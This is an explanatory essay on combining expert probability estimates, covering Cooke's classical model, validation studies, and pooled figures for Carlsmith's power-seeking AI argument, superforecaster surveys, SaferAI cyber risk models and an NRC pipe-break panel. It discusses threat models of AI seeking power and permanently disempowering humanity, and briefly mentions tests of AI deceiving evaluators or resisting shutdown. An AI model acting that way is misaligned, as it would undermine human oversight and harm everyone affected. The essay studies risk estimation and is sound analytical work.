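| Expert | 90% range | True answers outside it | Calibration | Information | Weight without a cutoff |
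|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 to 70 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 79% |
| D | 40 to 60 | 4 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 20% |
| E | 45 to 55 | 6 | 0.0018 | 1.76 | 0.6% |

E's ranges are a quarter as wide as C's, so E's information score is roughly three times as high, but E's calibration score is about 460 times lower. Cooke calls information a "slow" function and calibration a "fast" one. In practice, an expert's weight depends mainly on calibration, and information mostly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

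A cutoff of 0.05 removes E, who had 0.6% of the weight, and leaves C with 80% and D with 20%. This would hardly change a typical estimate. But if C, D and E put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 50%, the cutoff halves the pooled probability, from 0.56% to 0.28%, because half of it came from E.

### Why one or two experts get nearly all the weight

On average, one true answer in ten falls outside a calibrated expert's 90% ranges. The next table shows how quickly the calibration score drops as the number of misses in ten questions rises, assuming the misses split evenly between the two ends of the range and the hits split evenly around the median.

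| Misses out of ten | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.0018 |
| 8 | 0.000005 |
| 10 | 0.0000000006 |

The scores spread out because the probability of a run of surprises is roughly the product of their individual probabilities. Longer tests spread the scores further. With twenty questions and the same miss rates, C's calibration score would be about a hundred times D's instead of eight times.

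Real panels show similar gaps. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions each. The best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. In 12 of the studies, the pool with question-by-question weights had exactly the same scores as the best single expert, as happens when that expert receives all the weight. In a companion article, *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that less than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

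Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%. Concentrating the weight on one or two of them can move the combined estimate almost anywhere in that range.

| Weights | Linear pool |
|---|---|
| Equal | 12.2% |
| 90% on the expert who said 0.1%, 10% on the one who said 1% | 0.19% |
| 90% on the expert who said 50%, 10% on the one who said 10% | 46% |

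The last two figures differ by a factor of about 240. Keeping equal weights but replacing the linear pool with the geometric mean of odds would lower the estimate from 12.2% to 0.64%, a factor of 19. On a panel like this, the estimate can depend more on who does best on ten test questions than on which average the analyst uses.

### Testing the weights on held-out questions

Performance weights had a higher combined score, the product of calibration and information, than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. Their score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights. But this comparison favors performance weights, because the analyst chose them to do well on the same questions used to score them.

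Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the pool on the rest. They did this for every possible split and averaged the results for each study. A study with ten questions, for example, has 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for testing. Performance weights still scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would occur about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Their typical advantage fell to a factor of 1.4.

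Performance weights also failed in some cases that the average does not show. In a study of surgical procedures, they did better than equal weights on the full set of questions but less than half as well on held-out ones. Colson and Cooke suggest that such a result might justify using equal weights for that panel.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the studies, but this advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, equal weights were better calibrated on average, scoring 0.54 against 0.43.

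A narrower range is useful to someone planning for sea-level rise, but the benefit is less clear for an analyst who wants a single probability of catastrophe. The closest available comparison for that analyst is the accuracy of the pooled medians. The simplest method, an equal average of the experts' medians, had typical errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted pool of whole distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling distributions instead of medians, and unequal weights reduced the remaining error by only about a tenth.

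### Clemen's critique and the replies

In 2008, Robert Clemen objected that the existing evidence for the classical model came from scoring it on the same questions used to set the weights. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. Two equally good methods would produce a result at least that favourable about 21% of the time, so this was weak evidence of an advantage. In later tests of this kind, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies but not across a larger set of 40.

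Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining record favours the first expert by four to one, so that expert gets 80% of the weight. The analyst then scores the pool on the removed tail, to which it now gives a probability of only 32%. The same thing happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head. Over ten tosses, the method makes the pool look about a hundred times less likely to be right than it is.

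The bias is real, but the example also shows that the weights are unstable. A single toss moves an expert from 50% of the weight to 80%, however many tosses came before it. The classical model's weights are volatile too. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests validate the weighting method but not any particular set of weights. On the five-member AI panel, moving all the weight from one expert to another could change the pooled probability by a factor of 50,000.

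Other replies split the questions into larger groups. For the 13 panels with at least 16 questions, Cooke divided the questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani ran every possible split for 62 studies, and Colson and Cooke report that performance weights won in 45 of them. The true answer was also closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of about 75 million predictions, but these are far from independent because they reuse the same questions many times.

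Cooke, who created the model, co-wrote both of the main papers defending it, so replications by others would be more convincing. Some replication attempts have used different software and got different scores from the same data. Colson and Cooke say Eggstaff's program is the only one checked against the model's standard software.

Another worry is that the best performers on ten questions were just lucky. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling each question's answers among the members of a panel, a thousand times per study. If differences in performance were only noise, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, however, the experts' average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Some experts are therefore better than others at questions of this kind, though Cooke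 and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

### Test questions for AI catastrophes

Goossens and Cooke write in *Expert judgement* that the model's fundamental assumption is that performance on the test questions indicates performance on the real ones. The test questions should therefore resemble the real ones as closely as possible. Goossens and Cooke consider ten test questions enough. If the experts' own field offers none, the analyst can take them from an adjacent field.

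Analysts did this in a study of toxic chemicals for the Dutch government, which needed to know what concentrations would kill 10%, 50% and 90% of people exposed for half an hour. Nobody can test this on humans, so the analysts broke poisoning down into parts, such as how fast the body absorbs a substance and which organs it damages, and looked for animal data and similar chemicals that matched at least one part. They got usable results for three of the five chemicals. For one of these, ammonia, equal weights scored better than performance weights.

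An analyst could break down AI misuse in the same way. For a cyberattack on a power grid, the analyst might test experts by asking how many utilities had left a known flaw unrepaired after a month, or how often professional testers got from an office network to the control systems. For an epidemic, the analyst might ask how often novices completed a laboratory procedure with an AI system's help, or how far past outbreaks spread before anyone noticed them. These questions have measurable answers, and an expert who does badly on them should probably get less weight on the corresponding harm step.

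Such questions are much harder to find for the loss of control over AI systems. Goossens and Cooke hold that a problem suits expert judgment only if relevant theories and measurements exist, even when nobody can measure the quantity itself. Questions could come from tests of whether AI systems deceive their evaluators or resist shutdown. But experts disagree about whether the results help predict the behavior of far more capable systems. That disagreement is one reason their estimates differ, so an analyst who chooses these questions has already taken a side in it.

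An expert can also pass the classical model's test without showing any ability to tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance. The test checks whether 5% of the true answers fall below the expert's low values and 5% above the high ones. Testing the ability to judge small probabilities directly takes many more questions. Suppose an expert gives ten unrelated events a 0.1% chance each, but their true chance is 1%. There is about a 90% chance that none of them will happen, so the expert will probably look right. It would take about 300 such events to have a 95% chance of at least one happening.

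This is a reason to test and weight experts on harm steps, whose probabilities are often between 5% and 50%, and to have the analyst multiply those probabilities. This approach doesn't help with experts who give only one probability for the whole catastrophe.

### Does a short-range record carry over?

An analyst can easily collect forecasts of how AI systems will score on a benchmark in six months, or how many AI incidents the press will report next year. The validation studies test whether performance on some questions predicts performance on similar ones in the same study, so they don't show whether skill at these short-term questions carries over to catastrophes decades away. Cooke and colleagues warn that cross-validation results might not extend to the real questions if differences in performance come from circumstances specific to the test.

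The case for using short-range records is that they show general habits, such as overconfidence, that probably affect long-range estimates too. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time on benchmark questions is unlikely to be well calibrated about extinction.

Experts' forecasting records help show who is right about catastrophe only if the competing views predict different short-term results. Under Raiffa's method of updating weights, two experts who gave the same forecasts for next year's benchmarks keep the same relative weights whatever the results, even if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.1%. Someone who predicts rapid progress may do well on benchmark questions for years and still be wrong about what attackers will do with AI systems or how well defenders will respond.

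Another concern is that the scoring rule rewards honesty only on the test questions. Nobody will score the catastrophe estimate in time to affect the expert's weight, so an expert who wants to influence policy can earn a high weight with honest test answers and then exaggerate the probability of catastrophe.

### Weighting by forecasting record

A simpler method, which needs no new test questions, is to weight people by their scores in past forecasting contests, often the Brier score, which is the average squared error of their probabilities. Cooke objects that adding up scores question by question is a poor test of calibration. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or 100 times in 100. The objection matters less when the experts all forecast the same events, because anyone who noticed the coin was biased would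 score better.

Selecting superforecasters is an extreme form of weighting by tested performance. Colson and Cooke note that it effectively gave zero weight to 98% of participants in the forecasting project that identified the superforecasters. The project's questions were about current events, which resolve quickly and seldom require technical knowledge.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate for AI extinction was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. The table applies different weights to these two medians, treating each as a single answer.

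| Weight on superforecasters | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 80% | 0.90% | 0.58% |
| 98% | 0.43% | 0.40% |

The two medians differ by a factor of eight, so the choice of weights can change the result by at most that factor. Individual answers differ far more, so weighting individuals could change it much more.

Many AI specialists have never entered a forecasting contest. If an analyst treats a missing record as a bad one, the pooled figure will be close to the superforecasters' estimate, even though the specialists haven't been shown to forecast badly. If the analyst gives people without a record an average weight, the result depends on how many of them are on the panel.

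Jackson and colleagues report that some participants in their 2026 workshop on AI risk modeling expected well-calibrated generalists to match specialists on certain estimates, while others doubted this for highly technical questions. The paper leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much an AI capability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack. It notes that few people know both a risk domain and AI well, so a specialist may lack relevant knowledge too.

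One compromise is to use different experts for different steps toward harm. In the three-step epidemic example, suppose Expert A has a good record of forecasting terrorism and disease outbreaks, while Expert B has spent years working with pathogens. The analyst could use A's 20% for the chance that the group tries, B's 40% for a successful release and A's 10% for wide spread. The product is 0.8%, compared with 0.1% from A's answers alone and 10% from B's. But if B assumed a well-funded group with trained staff, while A was thinking mostly of amateurs when estimating 20%, the 0.8% is too high.

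## One set of AI risk estimates under each rule

Most of the panels in the examples so far were invented, but the reviewers of a report by Joe Carlsmith form a real one. They gave estimates for separate harm steps as well as for the whole catastrophe. Carlsmith wrote the report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It examines how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

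### Six premises and twelve reviewers

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and the probability of each is conditional on the earlier ones being true. In simplified form they are:

- Timelines: by 2070, it is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power.
- Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
- Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
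- High-impact failures: some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
- Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value of humanity's future.

Carlsmith's own answers multiply to about 5%. He later raised his estimate to about 10%, although Bates found no published change to the individual premises.

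Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft. Twelve of them allowed it to publish their probabilities.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Final figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
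| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% | 50% | – | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
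| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

These judgments date from 2021 to 2023. They illustrate the arithmetic but are not a guide to what these people, or experts in general, think now.

The final figures span more than six and a half orders of magnitude. Thorstad's is 1 in 5 million, although he gave each separate premise a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. A floor of 1 in 1,000 on the premises would therefore leave his estimate unchanged, while the same floor on the final figures would raise it by a factor of 5,000.

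A reviewer's final estimate can differ from the product of their answers. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 43.5%, but his final estimate was 65%. He and Soares both worried about the "multi-stage fallacy", the idea that splitting an event into many steps biases the total downwards. People may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or may avoid answers close to 100%. Avoiding high answers can lower the total a lot, since six answers of 98% multiply to 89%, while six of 90% multiply to 53%. Soares used fewer steps, giving 85% for timelines, 95% for a version of alignment difficulty and 95% for a catastrophe given both, which multiply to about 77%.

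Lifland was concerned instead that the premises leave out some routes to disaster. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI by any route at 35% to 40%, compared with 30% for Carlsmith's route.

### Pooling the final figures

The calculations below treat "above 77%" as 77% and "below 0.001%" as 0.001%, and give every reviewer the same weight. The extremized estimates use even odds as the baseline, with factors of 1.73 and 2.5.

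| Panel | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Extremized by 1.73 | Extremized by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.28% | 0.054% | 0.0019% |
| Without the lowest | 18.3% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 0.31% | 0.024% |
| Without the two lowest | 20.1% | 6.25% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Without the two highest | 5.9% | 2% | 0.45% | 0.0088% | 0.00014% |

For the full panel, the combined estimate ranges from about one in 50,000 to about one in six depending on the pooling rule, a nearly 9,000-fold difference. Someone who reported "the combined estimate of twelve reviewers" without naming the rule could choose any figure in that range.

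Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates account for 71% of the linear pool, so removing them cuts it to about a third of its value. Removing Thorstad's raises it only because the total is divided by one fewer person. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both high and low estimates. Removing Thorstad's low estimate multiplies it by 2.7, which is about as large a change as removing both Soares's and Kokotajlo's high ones, which divides it by 2.8.

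The answers that most influence the geometric mean are not always the most reliable. According to the published table of reviews, Anonymous 2 may have misunderstood the last premise. Without that reviewer, the geometric mean of odds nearly doubles, to 2.4%, while the linear pool rises only to 18.3%.

The two estimates given as limits also affect each rule differently. If "above 77%" meant 90%, the linear pool would rise by about one percentage point, to 17.9%, and the geometric mean of odds would rise from 1.28% to 1.39%. If "below 0.001%" meant 0.0001%, the linear pool would barely change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 1.06%.

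The lognormal formula greatly overestimates the gap between the two averages on this panel. The reviewers' log-odds have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, for which the formula gives a ratio of 40,000. The actual ratio is 13 (16.8% to 1.28%). The formula assumes that the log-odds spread as far above the middle as below it, but here the long tail is towards zero probability.

Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 gives 31% if the analyst starts from 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.054% from even odds. But the reviewers had all read the same report, which is a reason to extremize very little and so to give little weight to either estimate.

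### Multiplying first or pooling first

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a separate probability for each of the six premises. An analyst can either multiply each reviewer's six probabilities and pool the nine products, or pool the nine probabilities for each premise and multiply the six results.

| Pooling rule | Multiply, then pool | Pool, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 11.2% | 5.6% |
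| Geometric mean of odds | 1.35% | 4.6% |
| Median | 3.5% | 9.6% |

The order of pooling changes every result by a factor of two or more. Pooling each premise first halves the linear pool's result but raises the other two. It also nearly removes the difference between the two averages, which are 5.6% and 4.6% in this order but 11.2% and 1.35%, a factor of eight apart, in the other. An analyst who pooled step by step could conclude that the choice between the two averages hardly matters for this panel.

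For the linear pool, the explanation is the covariance between a reviewer's answers to different premises. If *x* and *y* are a reviewer's answers to two premises, then

average of *xy* = (average of *x*) × (average of *y*) + covariance of *x* and *y*

The covariance is positive when reviewers who give a high probability to one premise tend to give a high probability to the other. For example, the answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment have a correlation of 0.91 across the nine reviewers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anonymous 1 gave high probabilities to both, while Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Thorstad gave low probabilities to both. The average answers are 52.2% and 53.3%, which multiply to 27.8%. Multiplying each reviewer's two answers first and then averaging the products gives 35.3%. The difference of 7.5 percentage points is the covariance.

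The next table adds the premises one at a time.

| Premises up to and including | Average of the reviewers' products | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Incentives | 39.7% | 41.6% |
| Alignment difficulty | 24.4% | 21.7% |
| High-impact failures | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| Disempowerment | 11.9% | 6.7% |
| Catastrophe | 11.2% | 5.6% |

At the second premise, the average of the reviewers' products is slightly lower than the product of their averages, because their estimates for timelines and incentives have negative covariance. Thorstad and Anonymous 1, for example, thought the technology was likely to arrive but were less convinced that people would have strong incentives to use it, while Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel thought the reverse. From the third premise on, differences in the reviewers' general level of worry have a larger effect than this pattern.

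The largest gap is for the disempowerment premise. Adding it reduces the average product from 16.2% to 11.9%, which implies a pooled conditional probability of 74%, while the plain average of the nine answers is 53%. Raiffa's method of updating weights would also give 74% if the first four premises turned out to be true. Kokotajlo and Lifland would then have 59% of the weight between them, and Thorstad about 0.003%.

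On the mixture reading, the correct linear pool is 11.2%, not 5.6%. Pooling each premise first is easier to defend when different people know about different steps, as with a virologist and a specialist in terrorism. Carlsmith's reviewers do not fit that description well, because they all judged the whole argument, and their answers to several premises probably reflect the same views about how controllable advanced AI will be.

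Covariance can't explain the results for the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of probabilities is 1.2% for these reviewers whether their answers are pooled before or after multiplication, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Using odds makes the order matter because high answers can offset low ones on the log-odds scale. For alignment difficulty, the reviewers' answers of 75% and 80% partly offset Thorstad's 0.1%, and the geometric mean of odds is 39%, compared with 26% for the geometric mean of probabilities. All nine products are below 50%, most of them far below, so the others offset his 1 in 5 million much less.

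The median rises for another reason, which is that one sceptical answer can give a reviewer a low product even if they are at or above the middle of the panel on most premises. Anonymous 1 answered 90% for timelines, 80% for alignment difficulty and 90% for disempowerment, but only 10% for high-impact failures. Such answers have little effect on the median for each premise, and the product of those medians, 9.6%, is higher than the products of six of the nine reviewers. The same thing happens with three people and two premises if one person answers 90% and 10%, another answers 10% and 90%, and the third answers 90% to both. The median for each premise is 90%, so the product of the medians is 81%, but the median of the three people's products is 9%.

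A reader who sees only the pooled answer to each step can't undo the pooling, so studies that split a catastrophe into harm steps need to publish each expert's answers as a linked set.

### The superforecasters of 2023

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, later asked a group of them to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The forecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them. The published figures are medians of everyone's latest forecasts as of May 2023.

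| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| All six, as a direct estimate | 1% | 5% |
| All six, by multiplying the rows above | 0.2% | 5% |

The forecasters' direct estimate is about five times the product of their medians, whereas for the nine reviewers the product of the medians was higher than the median of the products. The direction can reverse when most answers on each premise are low and a few are high. If three people give two premises probabilities of 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%, both medians are 10% and their product is 1%, but the median of the three products is 9%. This effect can be large when medians are low, such as the 5% for disempowerment.

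The multi-stage fallacy is another possible explanation. Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether the product of their own answers differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. If many of them thought that splitting the question into steps made the product too low, they may have given a higher direct estimate. Multiplying each person's answers before taking the median corrects the first problem but not this one, because each person's product would still be too low.

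Multiplied together, the forecasters' probabilities for the first three premises were twice Carlsmith's, while those for the last three were lower than his by a factor of nearly fifty. Carlsmith regards the final premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. Replacing the forecasters' 40% for this premise with his 95% raises the product of their six probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%. An analyst might therefore prefer to pool only the first five premises and let readers judge the sixth.

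The forecasters also answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. The later date explains some of the difference from 1%, but the forecasters also gave 80% to Carlsmith's own timelines premise. He defines the relevant systems differently from AGI, so 80% and 40% can both be right, though he was unsure whether the definitions justify so large a gap.

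How answers are recorded can also affect the pooled estimate. The original data listed one forecaster's answers to several questions as 0.01%. After reading that person's written review, Carlsmith changed them to entries such as "less than .5%" and "no answer". On a panel of 21, replacing one answer of 0.01% with 0.5% raises the geometric mean of odds by about a fifth. It would not change the median unless it moved the forecaster across the middle of the panel's ranking.

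### Drawing each premise from a different person

Bates applied a version of Carlsmith's argument to a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The survey assumed that someone would invent AGI, and it replaced the timelines premise with one about whether anyone would deliberately give an AI system a catastrophic task. The table lists the average answers for the whole group.

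| Step, given the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately sets AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| This grows into permanent disempowerment | 57.0% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% |
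| Direct answer for the whole chain | 23.2% |

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took one respondent's answer to the first question, another respondent's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers. The results had a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%, the headline figure, and an ordinary average of 9.65%.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations when estimates suggest there should be many. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the universe contains ten billion other civilizations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so seeing none should not be surprising. Bates argued that average risks are misleading in a similar way.

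But the 50% in this example is an ordinary average of two chances of an empty universe: 100% if the coin lands one way and zero if it lands the other. The equivalent figure for the AI simulation is the ordinary average, 9.65%.

One reader's example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Someone draws a ball from one of several urns, and the overall chance of a dangerous ball is 10%. The same 10% can be described in several ways, depending on how the analyst divides up the uncertainty:

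| Description of the urns | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Half have a 9.9% risk, half 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Half have a 1% risk, half 19% | 10% | 4.6% |
| One in ten has a 99.1% risk, the rest 0.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

The reader used the example to argue about policy. If people can influence only the draw from an urn, they can learn where effort would help by knowing which urns are dangerous. But dividing urns into safe and dangerous doesn't show that effort is wasted in most cases if people can also influence which urn is chosen. Another problem is that the geometric means, calculated here from the reader's figures, fall by a factor of more than thirty although the chance of danger never changes.

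Another reader defended the geometric mean of odds but objected to the independent draws. This reader thought Bates should have taken each respondent's probability for the whole chain and pooled those. On this view, mixing answers from different people ignores how each person's answers are related and produces combinations nobody believes. For example, it could pair a very pessimistic estimate on alignment with a very optimistic one on disempowerment.

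Multiplying each of Carlsmith's nine reviewers' six premise probabilities and averaging the results gives 11.2%. If a computer instead draws each premise's probability separately from a randomly chosen reviewer, the expected product is 5.6%, the same as multiplying the six premise averages. Mixing the reviewers' answers this way lowers the geometric mean of odds only from 1.35% to about 1.25%, because the sum of the premises' average logarithms doesn't depend on how the answers are matched.

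The two objections therefore affect different figures. If the respondents' answers were correlated like the reviewers', the independent draws made the 9.65% too low but had much less effect on the 1.6%, which is low mainly because of the geometric mean. The direct answers also suggest that 9.65% is too low. They average 23.2%, more than twice as much, although part of that gap could come from people judging the whole chain differently from its steps. The self-described experts' direct answer, 39.1%, was also higher than the product of their averages, 29.6%.

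The averages in the essay's table are probably not ordinary means. With independent draws, the product of the ordinary means should be close to the average of the simulated products, which is 9.65%, but the table's averages multiply to 18.7%. A natural explanation is that they are geometric means of odds, which tend to exceed ordinary means when most answers are well above 50%. If so, a reader who compares 18.7% with 1.6% is comparing two pooling rules as well as two treatments of uncertainty.

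Bates also replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% so they could be converted to odds. The essay acknowledges that someone who answered 99.9% therefore counted as more certain than someone who answered 100%. With 42 respondents, the choice of substitute for zero matters little. Using 0.1% instead of 1% would divide the pooled odds for a step by only about 1.06 for each answer of zero.

### Keeping each expert's answers together

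In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk research organisation, published cyber risk models that avoid the problem of mixed answers. Murray and colleagues built the models to draw each simulation run from one randomly chosen expert, so their result corresponds to the 11.2% figure for Carlsmith's reviewers rather than the 5.6% figure.

Besides the links between harm steps, the method keeps the links between each expert's estimates of the four factors that the models multiply: the chance that an attack succeeds, the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year and the damage per successful attack. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave all four factors unchanged, and another thinks it will triple the attackers and attempts and double the success rate and damage. The second expert expects 36 times as much harm, so the two estimates average 18.5 times the present level. Averaging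 each factor before multiplying gives 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 9 times the present level.

Fitting a curve to each expert's range, instead of using only the best guess, matters for lopsided estimates. For quantities such as damage, the mean of the fitted curve is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value)/6

If the damage curve runs from $0.1 million to $20 million and the most likely value is $1 million, the mean is about $4 million. Pooling only the most likely values would leave out about three quarters of the expected damage.

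Drawing from one expert at a time does not capture every dependence. Suppose an expert thinks two attack steps each have either a 20% or an 80% chance of success, depending on how capable AI turns out to be, and considers the two possibilities equally likely. Each step averages 50%, so separate draws give a 25% chance that both succeed. But if AI is equally helpful for both steps, the right figure is the average of 4% and 64%, or 34%. SaferAI reduces this problem in its models by asking for estimates at a stated level of performance on AI benchmarks, which removes part of the shared uncertainty. The models omit the remaining links, such as the one between the chance of success and the number of attackers it attracts.

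*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes nine attack scenarios, but human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds.

The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew when the imagined AI system could solve harder benchmark tasks, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%. Among the attack steps, they disagreed widely about moving from one computer to others inside a network. They also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at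 hacking would be any better at getting victims to pay.

These differences produce a long upper tail in the estimate of total harm. For the human panel, at least three quarters of the simulated values fall below the mean. Reporting the median instead would give a considerably lower figure from the same nine people.

Giving all nine experts equal weight assumes that none is obviously less reliable, but their answers give some reason to doubt that. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The study also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. An outlier with a narrow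 range is as likely as any other expert to be selected in each run, so the pooling step does not correct for overconfidence.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model that answered as five invented cybersecurity experts. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of such simulated experts' estimates for each parameter, then multiply the means. This discards any tendency of one simulated expert to give consistently higher estimates than another.

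The loss is probably small, because the simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Most of that gap must come from the experts' answers, since averaging five similar opinions in a different order could not produce it.

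## A precedent from nuclear safety

In the early 2000s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a panel of experts how often the pipes that carry cooling water through a reactor would break. For the largest breaks, their answers spanned about seven orders of magnitude, slightly more than those of Carlsmith's reviewers. The NRC planned to base a safety rule on the pooled figures, and its staff and advisers argued for years about how to calculate them.

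### Twelve experts and a broken pipe

US plants must have emergency cooling that can cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's main cooling circuit. Engineers widely regard such a break as extremely unlikely. The Commission therefore wanted to set a smaller "transition break size", the largest break to which the full requirements would apply. In 2004 it suggested using the size at which breaks have a mean frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year.

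No reactor of this type had ever had a large break, and pipes can fail in too many ways for a computer model to cover. NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, published as a draft in 2005 and in final form in 2008, therefore relied on twelve specialists from industry, consultancies, research laboratories and a Swedish regulator. They considered six break sizes, from half an inch to 31 or 41 inches across, in boiling water reactors, which make steam in the reactor vessel, and pressurized water reactors, which keep the water liquid and make steam in separate steam generators.

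The panel first agreed on how to divide up the problem, and a few members calculated break frequencies for some well-defined cases. Each panelist then compared other pipes and components with these cases in a private, day-long session. For each answer, they gave a midpoint and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They could revise their answers after hearing the group's reasons. The analysts added up each panelist's answers, then pooled the totals across panelists.

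The panelists mostly agreed on which kinds of damage mattered, but their numerical estimates differed. For half-inch breaks in pressurized water reactors, where there was a record, the highest midpoint was only 8 times the lowest. For 7-inch breaks in boiling water reactors, the highest was more than 1,700 times the lowest.

### What changed the pooled estimate

The analysts started with a geometric mean of the panelists' estimates and tested how much other choices would change it.

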